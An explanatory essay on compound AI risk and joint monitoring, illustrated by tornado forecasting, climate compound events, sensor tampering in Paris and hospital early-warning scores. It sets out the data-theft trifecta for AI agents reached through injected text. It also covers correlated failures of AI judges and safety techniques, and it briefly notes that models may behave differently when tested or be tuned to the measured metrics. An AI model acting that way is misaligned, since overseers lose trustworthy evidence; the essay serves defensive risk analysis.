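# How AI risks combine, and why watching one indicator at a time can miss them

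## How acceptable readings can add up to a hazard

A compound hazard, also called convergent risk, is a danger that several conditions produce together, even if none of them is alarming alone. The idea comes up wherever people monitor a complicated system through several measurements, as in weather services, hospital wards, chemical plants and, more recently, the companies and public bodies that oversee advanced AI. Those who oversee AI can measure a model's score on tests of dangerous ability, how readily it misbehaves, how many people use it and how well its safeguards hold. If they compare each measurement only with its own limit, the danger from the combination can grow while every measurement stays within its limit. The usual example is a weather station, where someone has to read the separate dials together to see a storm coming.

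In its loosest form, the idea that AI risks combine means only that everything is connected, which is true but doesn't help anyone decide when to raise an alarm. Epidemiology has a counterpart. VanderWeele and Knol (2014) point out in *A Tutorial on Interaction* that if two exposures each affect a disease, they must interact on at least one mathematical scale, so finding an interaction "on some scale" is "relatively uninteresting".

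A version worth testing is more specific and has two parts. The first is that in some identifiable cases, every measurement stayed within a limit set beforehand, yet the combination made harm much more likely than the separate measurements would suggest. The second is that a rule for reading the measurements together would have raised the alarm sooner than any of the separate limits, without constant false alarms. That rule must also be set beforehand, because twenty measurements make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and after an accident somebody will always find a combination that looked odd the week before.

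Climate scientists have disagreed for decades about which combinations count as compound events, and the definition matters for monitoring. Brett, White and colleagues (2025), in *The growth in compound weather and climate event research*, cite Hewitt and Burton, who in 1971 used "compound hazard" for storms in which lightning, hail and wind act together "above their respective damage threshold". Monitoring each element against its own limit would catch such a storm, because every element has crossed its limit. In 2012 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also included combinations of events that are "not themselves extremes" but have an extreme impact together. Separate limits can miss these added combinations. Brett and colleagues add that a combination can also make an impact milder, and they found 366 papers on compound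 events from the decade after 2012. In 2020 Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues, in *A typology of compound weather and climate events*, attributed many climate-related disasters to such events and described their prediction as still in its infancy.

### The terms of monitoring

An indicator is a quantity that someone measures because it seems to bear on a risk. A threshold is a value of an indicator at which someone has said in advance that they will act. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference, describes thresholds that demand a specific action and are often defined using measurable "key risk indicators" such as tests of a model. Single-indicator monitoring means comparing each indicator only with its own threshold. Joint monitoring means judging several indicators together, by a formula, a model or a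 written rule.

A monitor's value depends largely on its false alarm rate and its lead time. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless periods or cases in which the monitor raises an alarm. It is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which can be much higher when harm is rare. Suppose a monitor never misses and has a false alarm rate of 5%, and harm threatens in one week out of a thousand. Over a thousand weeks, the monitor will produce about fifty false alarms and one true one. People may well stop responding after the first dozen.

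Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it warns of. Whether it is long enough depends on how long the response takes. If the warning comes ten minutes before an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) copies data out of a company, there is enough time for an automatic cut-off to stop it, but not for a committee to meet first.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

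Some combinations are easy to miss because the indicators all cover the same part of the risk. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020), a guidance note for IPCC authors, describes the risks of climate impacts as the result of interactions between hazard, exposure and vulnerability, each of which can change over time. Hazard is the source of potential harm, exposure is who or what could be affected by it, and vulnerability is how easily those people or things are harmed. In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) apply this scheme to AI and stress that there is no risk if any of the three is absent. An eruption that reaches nobody, for example, is a hazard without a risk. The three authors think the European Union's AI Act falls short because it defines risk only as the probability of harm combined with its severity,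 which gives little guidance on where to intervene.

Their account of recommender systems, the software that selects which videos, posts or products a user sees, shows how much exposure can matter. A bad recommendation does little damage compared with a misdiagnosis or a wrongly identified military target, but the software reaches virtually everyone on a popular platform. Suppose one user in a hundred thousand comes to serious harm each year (an invented rate). If the audience grows from ten thousand people to a hundred million, the number seriously harmed rises from one every ten years to a thousand every year, even though the software is unchanged, any test of it gives the same result, and the average user is no more vulnerable.

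Something close to this happened in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zanotti and colleagues describe it as no great technical advance, since OpenAI had adapted an existing model for conversation. The new part was that anyone could use it for free, and a million people did so within five days. They therefore suggest, among other remedies, limiting the number of users at first and monitoring what happens.

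A test of dangerous capability measures the hazard but provides little information about the other two. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published safety rules, criticizes one developer on these grounds for tracking its risks by capability level. It gives the company half marks for monitoring and advises it to watch other indicators as well and to integrate them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) offers part of a method. For misuse risks, it proposes thresholds based on expected harm, which an analyst would estimate by feeding benchmark scores and the conditions of release into a risk model. The same score could then be acceptable for a model open to a few vetted users and unacceptable for one that anybody can download.

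### Four ways in which a combination can matter

Some harms occur only when several conditions are present together. An AI agent that can read private data, takes in text that strangers control and can send messages to the outside may let an attacker steal the data. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Without private data there is nothing worth stealing, without the strangers' text the attacker can't give the agent instructions, and without an outward channel the data stays where it is. Each condition is ordinary, and Willison notes that access to private data is among the most common reasons for giving a model tools. A company that approves permissions one at a time could therefore approve all three without noticing the danger. A rule against giving any agent all three is a simple remedy, at least on paper.

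Small weaknesses can also add up. An agent may have slightly wider permissions than it needs, slightly patchy logs and a slightly overworked human reviewer, each of which makes a bad error a little more likely to get through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government paper, uses the term "risk factors" for properties that raise the likelihood of failure without being failures themselves. According to the paper, a deployment can have several of them and still operate successfully. A monitor that raises an alarm at three risk factors will therefore also flag many systems that would have run without trouble.

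Safeguards can also fail together because they share a cause. If a company asks ten AI models to judge whether an answer is safe, most of them may overlook the same danger because they learned from similar data. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far such judges repeat one another's errors. In their main set of ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that the errors coincide. Even with this seemingly low correlation, the ten together provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. This matches the standard formula for n equally correlated observations, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), since 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) is roughly 3.5. In up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, one system came out significantly better only if the analysis ignored the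 shared errors.

Combining safeguards against catastrophe helps less when they tend to fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) start from the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each layer of protection has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.0000000001. If their failures coincide perfectly, the probability is 0.1, ten times that of a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

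A monitor that tracks each technique's failure rate separately could not detect a case between these extremes. Suppose that some circumstance occurs in 1% of situations and defeats all ten techniques at once, and that each technique also fails independently often enough to bring its total failure rate to 10%. Tested one by one, each technique fails 10% of the time, just as in the independent case. But the chance that all ten fail together is now about 1%, a hundred million times higher than in the independent case.

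It is less certain how much today's techniques overlap in the ways they fail. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques (methods for making AI systems behave as intended) with seven conditions under which techniques might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of those conditions are common to several techniques. Their analysis is theoretical, and they did not measure failure rates. The evidence that models make similar errors is firmer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and found more agreement among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors grow more alike as capability rises, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. An overseer who tracks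 only each judge's accuracy would therefore see steady improvement while the judges became worse at catching one another's mistakes.

Finally, two readings can each be normal and yet rarely occur together. A height of 1.90 metres is unremarkable in a man, and so is a weight of 55 kilograms, but a doctor who saw both in one patient would want to know more. In AI, an agent might solve hard problems at its usual rate while its written reasoning is as short as it normally is for easy ones, which could mean that it has found a way to cheat. Chemical engineers have ways to measure how far such a pair lies from the usual pattern. Rarity is weaker evidence than the other three kinds, though, because an unusual combination may be harmless; for example, the agent may just have become better at its work.

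### Measuring the interaction

For two conditions there is a simple measure of whether they do more together than apart. Let p stand for the rate of harm, and let two subscripts show whether each condition is present (1) or absent (0). Then p00 is the rate with neither condition, p10 and p01 are the rates with one condition alone, p11 is the rate with both, and the interaction is

I = p11 − p10 − p01 + p00

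VanderWeele and Knol reach this formula by subtracting the two separate effects, p10 − p00 and p01 − p00, from the joint effect, p11 − p00. A positive result means that the conditions together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative result means that they do less.

Suppose a company runs many agents, all of which can send messages to the outside, and counts how many leak data within a year. In this invented example, 1% of agents with neither private data nor text from strangers leak. The rate is 4% with private data only, 5% with text from strangers only, and 40% with both. If the effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 1 + 3 + 4 = 8%. The interaction accounts for the other 40 − 8 = 32 percentage points. An overseer who tolerates leak rates of up to 10% would accept either condition alone, and would also accept the two together after adding up their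 separate effects.

The 32-point interaction also measures how much more a precaution lowers the rate when the other condition is present. Taking private data away from an agent that sees no text from strangers lowers its rate by 3 points, from 4% to 1%. Taking it away from an agent that does see such text lowers the rate by 35 points, from 40% to 5%, which is 32 points more.

The table lists the invented rates alongside three examples from VanderWeele and Knol's tutorial. Only the lung cancer rates come from real patients.

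| Example | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | I, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks: private data, strangers' text (invented) | 1% | 4% | 5% | 40% | 32 |
| Lung cancer: smoking, asbestos | 0.11% | 0.95% | 0.67% | 4.50% | 2.99 |
| Two risks that only add (hypothetical) | 2% | 7% | 5% | 10% | 0 |
| A disease with two independent stages (hypothetical) | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.04 |

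Smokers who had worked with or lived near asbestos are the classic case, and they show why the scale matters. On a scale of differences, the joint risk is far above the sum of the separate risks. On a scale of ratios, it is below their product. Smoking multiplies the risk by about 8.6 and asbestos by about 6.1, which together would make roughly 53, but the observed figure is 41. VanderWeele and Knol prefer differences for deciding where to act, because differences reflect the number of people affected. Removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, although a comparison of ratios would favor starting with nonsmokers' homes.

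A positive interaction between two conditions doesn't show that they influence each other. For example, one condition may double the chance of a disease's first stage while another makes its second stage five times as likely. Neither affects how the other works, but their interaction is positive because the disease needs both stages. A cyberattack that requires a break-in and then a way to carry the data off has the same structure. For monitoring, it doesn't matter whether the conditions affect each other or each make a different required step more likely.

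A stricter test for harm that needs both conditions is whether p11 − p10 − p01 is above zero. If it is, and no other difference between the groups distorts the rates, then in some cases harm occurs with both conditions and would not have occurred with just one of them. The invented leak rates pass this test, with a result of 31 percentage points.

### When the claim fails

The claim is false in any case where one indicator alone would have warned as early, even if the interaction is very large. For example, if every agent in the company already has access to private data, that reading never varies, so an overseer loses nothing by watching only for text from strangers. One indicator is also enough if its condition always crosses its own threshold first.

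The claim is also false if the conditions do not interact, although their harms can still add up. In the hypothetical example with no interaction, an overseer with a limit of 8% would accept either condition alone but should refuse the two together, because the rate of harm is then 10%, five times the rate with neither. The overseer can work this out by adding the separate effects, and reading the conditions jointly would reveal no further danger. For safeguards, the equivalent finding would be that their failures are independent. For odd pairs of readings, it would be that harm follows them no more often than it follows ordinary pairs.

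A sceptic can also propose a simpler remedy, which is to lower each threshold until the dangerous cases trip it, but under the invented leak rates this would cause many false alarms. If each condition holds independently for a fifth of 10,000 agents, then 400 agents have both conditions, 3,200 have exactly one and 6,400 have neither, and the expected number of leaks in a year is 368. An alarm that sounds for either condition covers 3,600 agents and 304 of the leaks, with a false alarm rate of about 34%. An alarm that sounds only for the pair has a false alarm rate of 2.5%, but it covers 160 leaks and misses more than half. The joint alarm therefore picks out the few agents that most need attention, but some other precaution has to deal with the rest.

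All these comparisons need the four rates, which accidents seldom provide. An incident in which both conditions held is one observation towards p11. It doesn't show how often the two conditions occur together without harm, or how often one condition alone would have led to the same result. An experiment can measure all four rates by switching each condition on and off. Records from ordinary use can provide them only if the groups are otherwise alike, and they may well not be. For example, a company that gives an agent access to private data has probably also given it harder work.

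## What a weather station shows and what storm forecasters combine

A basic weather station measures temperature, humidity, air pressure and wind near the ground. On the afternoon before a severe thunderstorm, each of these readings can be ordinary for the season. The day may be warm and rather humid, with slightly low pressure and a fresh southerly wind. Many harmless days have one or two of these readings, but far fewer have all four.

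The weather-station image of AI risk is right that readings should be combined, but even a good formula for combining them can't make up for a quantity that nobody measures. Whether a storm forms depends largely on how quickly the temperature falls with height, which four dials at ground level can't measure. The Storm Prediction Center, the branch of the US National Weather Service that forecasts tornadoes and severe thunderstorms, therefore merges surface readings every hour with data on the upper air from the latest computer forecast. From these it calculates about 100 further quantities for each point on its map.

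### The ingredients of a storm

A thunderstorm cannot form unless three ingredients are all present, as Doswell, Brooks and Maddox explain in *Flash Flood Forecasting* (1996). The first is instability, which means the temperature falls fast enough with height that a rising parcel of saturated air becomes warmer than its surroundings and keeps rising by itself. The second is moisture, because water vapour gives off heat as it condenses, and without enough vapour the parcel never becomes warm enough. The third is lift, because something, such as a front, must push the parcel up to the height from which it can rise unaided. According to Wetzel and Martin (2001), forecasters had by then used this ingredients-based method for more than two decades.

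The method also helps forecasters decide what to watch. If no storm has formed, they work out which ingredient is missing and whether it will arrive while the others are still in place. On a humid, unstable afternoon they watch for a front, while on another day the front may already be there and they are waiting for moist air.

Doswell and colleagues treat the rate of rainfall as the product of the speed at which air rises, the water vapour it contains and the share of that water that reaches the ground. Total rainfall is this rate multiplied by its duration. If the air rises 50% faster and contains 50% more vapour than in an ordinary storm, and the storm takes 50% longer to pass, the total is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 times the ordinary amount, although no single factor has doubled. Adding the three increases would give only 2.5 times the ordinary amount.

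Doswell and colleagues decline to set firm thresholds for any of this. They offer 25 millimetres an hour and a duration of one hour only as very rough guidelines, and warn that thresholds can be "intellectual traps for the unwary", because a value that matters in one situation may be unimportant in another.

Strong tornadoes also need wind shear, a change in the wind's speed or direction with height. Shear helps turn an ordinary thunderstorm into a supercell, a storm with a lasting, rotating updraft. Most strong tornadoes come from supercells, but most supercells don't produce one, so forecasters need a way to tell which ones are likely to.

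### The Significant Tornado Parameter

For this purpose the Storm Prediction Center multiplies five quantities into a composite score, the Significant Tornado Parameter or STP. The center's page *Significant Tornado Parameter (STP)* describes its aim as highlighting the "co-existence of ingredients" for supercells that can produce significant tornadoes. A tornado counts as significant if its damage reaches at least 2 on the Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale, which runs from 0 to 5. Thompson, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Convective Modes for Significant Severe Thunderstorms in the Contiguous United States*, give the formula as

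STP = (CAPE / 1500) × (ESRH / 150) × (EBWD / 20) × ((2000 − LCL) / 1000) × ((200 + CIN) / 150)

CAPE (convective available potential energy) measures instability as the energy available to rising air. ESRH (effective storm-relative helicity) measures how much the wind near the ground can make the updraft rotate. EBWD (effective bulk wind difference) is the wind shear through roughly the lower half of the storm. LCL (lifting condensation level) is the height at which rising air becomes saturated, and it is low when the air near the ground is moist. CIN (convective inhibition) is the energy barrier that air must overcome before it can rise freely, expressed as a negative number.

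Three of the five terms have limits. The shear term drops to zero below 12.5 metres per second and stays at 1.5 above 30. The term for condensation height is 1 below 1,000 metres and zero above 2,000. The inhibition term is 1 when the barrier is weaker than −50 joules per kilogram and zero when it is stronger than −200. The whole score is also zero if the storm draws in its air from above the ground, according to *Composite Parameters*, which reproduces the center's help text. The shear term has an upper limit because Thompson, Edwards and Mead, in *An Update to the Supercell Composite and Significant Tornado Parameters*, saw no sign in their data that excessively strong shear made significant tornadoes more likely.

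The table applies the formula to three invented days. Each cell has the reading first and then the value of its term.

| Quantity | Moderate throughout | Extreme energy, little rotation | Slightly weak throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE (J/kg) | 1,800 → 1.2 | 5,000 → 3.33 | 1,350 → 0.9 |
| ESRH (m²/s²) | 180 → 1.2 | 15 → 0.1 | 135 → 0.9 |
| EBWD (m/s) | 22 → 1.1 | 22 → 1.1 | 18 → 0.9 |
| LCL (m) | 900 → 1 | 900 → 1 | 1,100 → 0.9 |
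| CIN (J/kg) | −40 → 1 | −40 → 1 | −65 → 0.9 |
| STP | 1.58 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

No measurement stands out on the moderate day, yet its score is more than four times that of the day with extreme energy. Someone who watched only CAPE would have raised the alarm on the wrong day. If the shear on that day had fallen to 10 metres per second, the score would have been zero, however high the energy.

The third day is the closest to the weather-station image. *Tornado*, a National Weather Service training sheet, lists a guide value for each ingredient: CAPE above 1,500, helicity above 150, shear above 39 knots (20 metres per second), condensation height below 1,000 metres and inhibition weaker than 50. Each term in the formula equals 1 at its guide value, so if every ingredient falls short, every term is below 1 and so is their product. The sheet's guide value for the score itself is also 1, so an alarm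 set at that level can never sound on a day when all five readings are on the safe side. To include the third day, it would have to be set lower, such as at 0.5.

### What the score adds, and at what cost

Thompson and colleagues calculated the score for 7,234 supercell cases in the United States between March 2005 and 2011. All the supercells without a tornado had produced hail at least 5 centimetres across or gusts of at least 33 metres per second. The last column of the table is the difference between the previous two columns.

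| What the supercell produced | Cases | STP 0.5 or more | STP 1 or more | STP between 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large hail or severe wind, no tornado | 1,966 | 33% | 20% | 13% |
| EF0 tornado | 2,693 | 59% | 43% | 16% |
| EF1 tornado | 1,573 | 69% | 54% | 15% |
| EF2 tornado | 662 | 78% | 65% | 13% |
| EF3 tornado | 269 | 84% | 75% | 9% |
| EF4 or EF5 tornado | 71 | 94% | 92% | 2% |

An alarm set at a score of 1 would have caught about 70% of the significant tornadoes, but it would also have gone off for 20% of the severe storms without a tornado. Many of the other alarms would have been for weak tornadoes, and fewer than a quarter of the supercells that scored at least 1 produced a significant tornado. An alarm set at 0.5 would have caught about 81% of the significant tornadoes, but it would have gone off for 33% of the severe storms without a tornado.

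The storms between those two levels matter most for the weather-station image, because a day on which every ingredient falls slightly short can't score above that range. The range contains 13% of the storms without a tornado and 11% of those with a significant one, so a score within it doesn't indicate that a severe supercell will produce a significant tornado. It also includes days with one strong and one weak ingredient, so these figures don't show what happens when all five are slightly weak. Still, they don't support the idea that strong tornadoes typically form when every reading is acceptable. There is much better evidence for the more modest claim that one alarming reading is a poor guide unless the other ingredients are also present.

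Spring had more significant tornadoes from supercells than any other season. It didn't have the greatest instability, the lowest condensation heights or the strongest shear, so a forecaster who ranked the seasons by any one of these measures would not have put it first. Winter storms tended to lack energy and summer storms to lack shear near the ground, but spring was not consistently weak in any ingredient.

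How much the combined score helps depends on which single indicator it replaces. CAPE alone is almost useless for separating isolated supercells with significant tornadoes from those without any, since the medians are 1,519 with and 1,459 without. Helicity does far better, with medians of 362 and 110, and a large majority of cases fall on the expected side of 200. A forecaster who could have only one reading should therefore choose helicity. There is some evidence that the combined score improves even on the better indicators. *Spatial distributions of tornadic near-storm environments by convective mode* (Thompson, Smith and colleagues, 2013) reports that the score separates weak from significant supercell tornadoes better than individual measures of wind or of heat and moisture do.

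These figures don't measure how much earlier a joint reading gives warning. The 2012 study matched each storm with the latest hourly analysis before it, so the readings are at most about an hour old. Its false alarm rates also leave out days when no severe storm formed. The formula has no term for lift, so high scores may cover a wide area where the sky stays clear. Thompson, Edwards and Mead added the inhibition term partly to reduce such false alarms on the center's maps, accepting that the formula would be slightly worse at separating dangerous supercells from harmless ones.

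Multiplying the readings also carries an error in any one of them into the score. Before a tornado of the highest category struck Greensburg, Kansas, the computer analysis had apparently made the air just above the ground too dry. It gave a CAPE of 883 joules per kilogram for the lowest layer of air, compared with 3,487 for air at the surface. With the other readings unchanged, the lower figure gives a score about a quarter as large. Thompson and colleagues therefore advise forecasters always to examine the separate components as well as the combined score.

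### Rain, surges and the Ahr flood

Tornado forecasters combine conditions at one place and time. Climate scientists use the broader idea of a compound event, which the typology by Zscheischler and colleagues defines as a combination of several drivers or hazards that contributes to a risk for society or the environment. An event is "preconditioned" if an earlier state makes a hazard worse, as when heavy rain falls on soaked ground, and "multivariate" if several drivers or hazards produce an impact together. It is "temporally compounding" if hazards follow one another, as when a second storm arrives before people have repaired their roofs, and "spatially compounding" if hazards in connected places add up, as when droughts hit several regions that supply the same grain market.

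These types concern when and where conditions meet, and they differ in what a monitor has to record. Reading every dial at one station at one moment is enough to detect only some multivariate events. Recognizing soaked ground requires a record of the past weeks, and noticing simultaneous droughts requires comparing regions that may have separate weather services.

A high sea can stop rainwater from draining away, so a coastal town that copes with either a storm surge or heavy rain may flood when both come together. How often that happens depends heavily on whether the two tend to coincide. Suppose, for illustration, that each occurs on 1% of days. If they are independent, both occur on 0.01% of days, or about once in 27 years. But the same storm can cause both. If one surge day in ten also has heavy rain, both occur on 0.1% of days, or about once in 2.7 years.

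The combination is now ten times as frequent, while the separate record of each gauge is unchanged. The correlation between the two conditions is only 0.09, which most people would dismiss as negligible. The town's engineers therefore need to find out both how much worse the two conditions are together, which is the interaction, and how often they coincide. If they get the interaction right but assume the conditions are independent, they will build as if the flood comes once in a generation when it actually comes every few years.

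Even a correct rain forecast isn't enough if nobody combines it with information about the state of the ground and the people in the flood's path. In July 2021, a devastating flood hit the Ahr valley in western Germany. Reichstein, Benson and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence*, write that the weather services' forecast and warning were timely and correct, but that the impact was not anticipated and preventive measures were inadequate.

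A few weeks earlier, similar weather had passed over north-eastern Germany and done almost no harm. Reichstein and colleagues attribute the difference to the north-east's flatter land and its sandier soils, which absorb rain faster. Any threshold for rainfall alone would have raised an alarm in both cases or in neither. A rule that combined rain with slope and soil could, in principle, have distinguished them. Doswell and colleagues had made the general point 25 years before, when they described a flash flood as a meteorological event together with a particular hydrological situation. The factors they listed included earlier rain, the size and shape of the river basin, and the extent of building.

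The combination is hard to calculate in practice. Water may behave differently from one street to the next, and maps of where people live and how vulnerable they are tend to be coarse. Some flood models partly failed in 2021 because they left out debris and changes in the landscape during the flood. Several countries have begun to forecast impacts as well as weather, but Reichstein and colleagues cite early studies in which this made little difference to outcomes, apparently because the warnings still lacked instructions on what to do.

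### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Storm forecasters have three advantages that people who monitor AI mostly lack. The first is physics. Doswell and colleagues wanted to explain why heavy rain happens, because a method based only on statistical associations may fail in another region or go out of date. A forecaster knows that no thunderstorm will form without moisture, however unusual the other readings are. People who monitor AI can call few conditions necessary with the same confidence, though Willison's three conditions for data theft through an AI agent are among them. Even with good physics, the tornado score involves judgment. Thompson, Edwards and Mead made the sensible choice to raise the divisor for CAPE to 1,500 so that energy and rotation would contribute about equally at their high values.

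Forecasters also have many past storms to learn from. The 2012 study drew on 22,901 severe-weather events from nine years, including 10,753 tornadoes. Even so, only 119 of the significant tornadoes with complete data came from storms arranged in lines, and just seven of those occurred in autumn. Thompson and colleagues considered these samples too small for a robust comparison across the seasons. Someone overseeing AI would be glad to have 119 well-documented serious incidents, but would still have to check whether those from older models applied to current ones. The physics of storms did not change between 2003 and 2011, but a developer may replace a model within months with one that has different abilities.

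The last advantage is that the atmosphere doesn't react to being watched. AI models may behave differently when they detect a test, and their developers can adjust them to do well on whatever an overseer measures. A hurricane warning changes what people do, but not the storm's course. Reichstein and colleagues point out that an evacuation can clog the roads and expose vulnerable people to new dangers, so a useful forecast of a hurricane's impact would have to include the effects of the warning itself.

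### A suspect thermometer in Paris

People can also react by changing the reading, if enough money depends on it. The temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris rose abruptly on the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026. Polymarket, an online betting platform, used the airport's weather station to settle bets on the city's highest temperature of the day. Successful bettors won $14,000 for the first evening and $20,000 for the second, according to the CNN report *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026). Météo-France, the national weather service, reported suspected tampering to the police. Some weather enthusiasts suspected that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody had confirmed the cause when the report was published.

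A temperature of 22 °C is not unusual for a spring day in Paris, so an alarm for implausibly high readings would not have gone off. Suspicion came from comparing the reading with earlier temperatures, humidity and betting volume. According to *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, the station's temperature on the second day peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall, then jumped that evening from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes. Humidity plunged at about the same time, according to the meteorologist Ruben Hallali, who was among those who alerted Météo-France. Betting volume was more than twice the usual level on each of the two days.

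These comparisons differ in what they can prove. The fall in humidity shows little about tampering, because air that warms by five degrees without gaining or losing water loses about a quarter of its relative humidity. A hairdryer near the instruments and a real burst of warm air could both have that effect. Other thermometers provide better evidence. No neighbouring station recorded matching changes, as Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reports in an account that draws on the French broadcaster BFMTV, which revealed the complaint on 20 April. A warm air mass large enough to heat the airport by five degrees should have affected at least some of them. (The Greek newspaper dates the 12-minute rise to 6 April, unlike Bloomberg.)

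Comparing several thermometers in this way is also joint monitoring, but it tests whether one of them can be trusted. Storm forecasters combine different quantities to find out whether a hazard is forming. The tornado score includes no test of whether a sensor can be trusted, as the Greensburg error shows. But comparing thermometers depends on the other stations being reliable. If someone raised the readings of a dozen neighbouring stations by a degree each, no single station would differ from the others.

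Early detection did not prevent the second incident either. Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, noticed the first spike the same evening, according to Kennedy and colleagues. The second came nine days later at the same station. Météo-France filed its complaint after physical observations on one of its instruments and an analysis of the sensor data, according to Antena 3's *Metoda incredibilă prin care a fost manipulat un pariu pe meteo*. On 19 April Polymarket switched its Paris bets to readings from Le Bourget airport, so they again depended on a single station.

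## Hospital early-warning scores

Hospital wards allow a more direct test of joint monitoring than storms do. Nurses take the same few readings from every patient several times a day, and hospitals record who later died, had a cardiac arrest or needed intensive care. In 2012 the Royal College of Physicians, a British professional body for doctors, introduced the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which combines these readings into one score, and in 2017 it revised the score as NEWS2. In England, every ambulance trust and 76% of acute hospital trusts now use NEWS2, according to *Predicting patient deterioration with physiological data using AI*, the protocol for a systematic review.

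### Seven observations and one total

A nurse scores each of six vital signs from 0 to 3, depending on how far it is from normal, and adds 2 points if the patient is receiving oxygen, for a maximum total of 20. The table shows an invented patient's scores, using the point bands from the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

| Observation | Patient's reading | Points | Readings that score 3 |
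|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate, per minute | 22 | 2 | 8 or less, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 | 91% or less |
| Air or oxygen | Air | 0 | None (oxygen scores 2) |
| Systolic blood pressure, mmHg | 108 | 1 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse, per minute | 105 | 1 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | New confusion, or anything less than alert |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 | 35.0 °C or less |
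| Total | | 6 | |

The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) recommends that patients with a total of 5 or more get an urgent assessment, usually by a ward doctor or a nurse from the acute team, and new readings at least every hour. For patients with a total of 7 or more, it recommends an emergency team with critical-care skills. It also advises staff to consider sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in anyone with signs of infection and a total of at least 5. This advice applies to the patient in the table, who has a fever and a total of 6.

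NEWS2 also has a single-indicator threshold. A score of 3 on any one observation prompts a review by a doctor, whatever the total. The patient in the table doesn't score 3 on anything, so a ward that relied on this threshold alone would not call anyone. Lowering the threshold to 2 would flag this patient's breathing rate, but it would also flag every patient on oxygen.

### One extreme sign or several mild ones

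In the original NEWS, a score of 3 on one observation counted as much as a total of 5. The group that designed the score agreed on this rule as a practical compromise, without evidence that the two were equally dangerous. In *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores*, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015) tested whether they were. They used 942,887 complete sets of readings from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth, England, and counted deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned admissions to intensive care within 24 hours of each set.

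The hospital was a good place to study this because the same rule applied to patients with totals of 3, 4 and 5, whether or not one of their readings was extreme. During the study period, staff had to call for help only at a total of 6 or more, and a score of 3 on a single reading did not require them to do anything.

The two triggers indicated very different levels of risk. Patients with a total of 3 from one extreme reading, with everything else normal, had about a quarter of the odds of an adverse event compared with patients with a total of 5. Patients with a total of 3 from smaller deviations had about a fifth of the odds of patients with a total of 5, and the difference between the two groups with a total of 3 was not statistically significant. Each extra point on the total roughly doubled the risk. The total mattered much more than whether the points came from one sign or several.

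Jarvis and colleagues then calculated how each rule would have affected the hospital each day. The percentages are shares of all such events. The row for deaths includes deaths that followed a cardiac arrest or an admission to intensive care, so the rows for the three separate events add up to more than the last row.

| Per day | Call a doctor for a total of 5 or more | Call also for any single 3 |
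|---|---|---|
| Calls | 220 | 307 |
| Deaths detected | 2.24 (94.6%) | 2.30 (96.9%) |
| Cardiac arrests detected | 0.35 (87.3%) | 0.37 (92.4%) |
| Intensive care admissions detected | 0.78 (92.2%) | 0.80 (95.1%) |
| Patients with any event detected | 2.99 (93.6%) | 3.08 (96.3%) |

The single-sign rule would have added 87 calls a day, a 40% increase, and detected 3% more patients. That is nearly a thousand extra calls for each additional patient, compared with about 74 calls per patient using the total score alone. Jarvis and colleagues consider the extra work disproportionate and warn that it could lead staff to ignore alarms. But the rule would also have detected about four in ten of the patients the total missed, or roughly one every 11 days in this hospital. A hospital with staff to spare might reasonably want to detect these patients, even though doctors might not have been able to save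 them.

Repeated readings improved detection more than the single-sign rule did. When the researchers used one random set of readings from each stay, a total-score threshold of 5 identified 70.5% of the sets that preceded an event, and adding the single-sign rule raised this to 75.2%. When they used all the readings nurses took, the total score alone detected 93.6% of the patients who had an event, because most of them had several chances to cross the threshold in the 24 hours before the event.

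The study has several limits as evidence about combinations. Jarvis and colleagues did not separate totals of 5 or more that included a 3 from those that didn't, so their results don't show how many of the detected patients resembled the one in the table. They also did not measure whether the total crossed its threshold before any single sign did. Nurses could call for help whenever they were worried, and may have done so more often for one alarming reading than for several mild ones, which would have made single extreme readings look safer than they are. Four of the eight authors had helped design the score from which NEWS derives.

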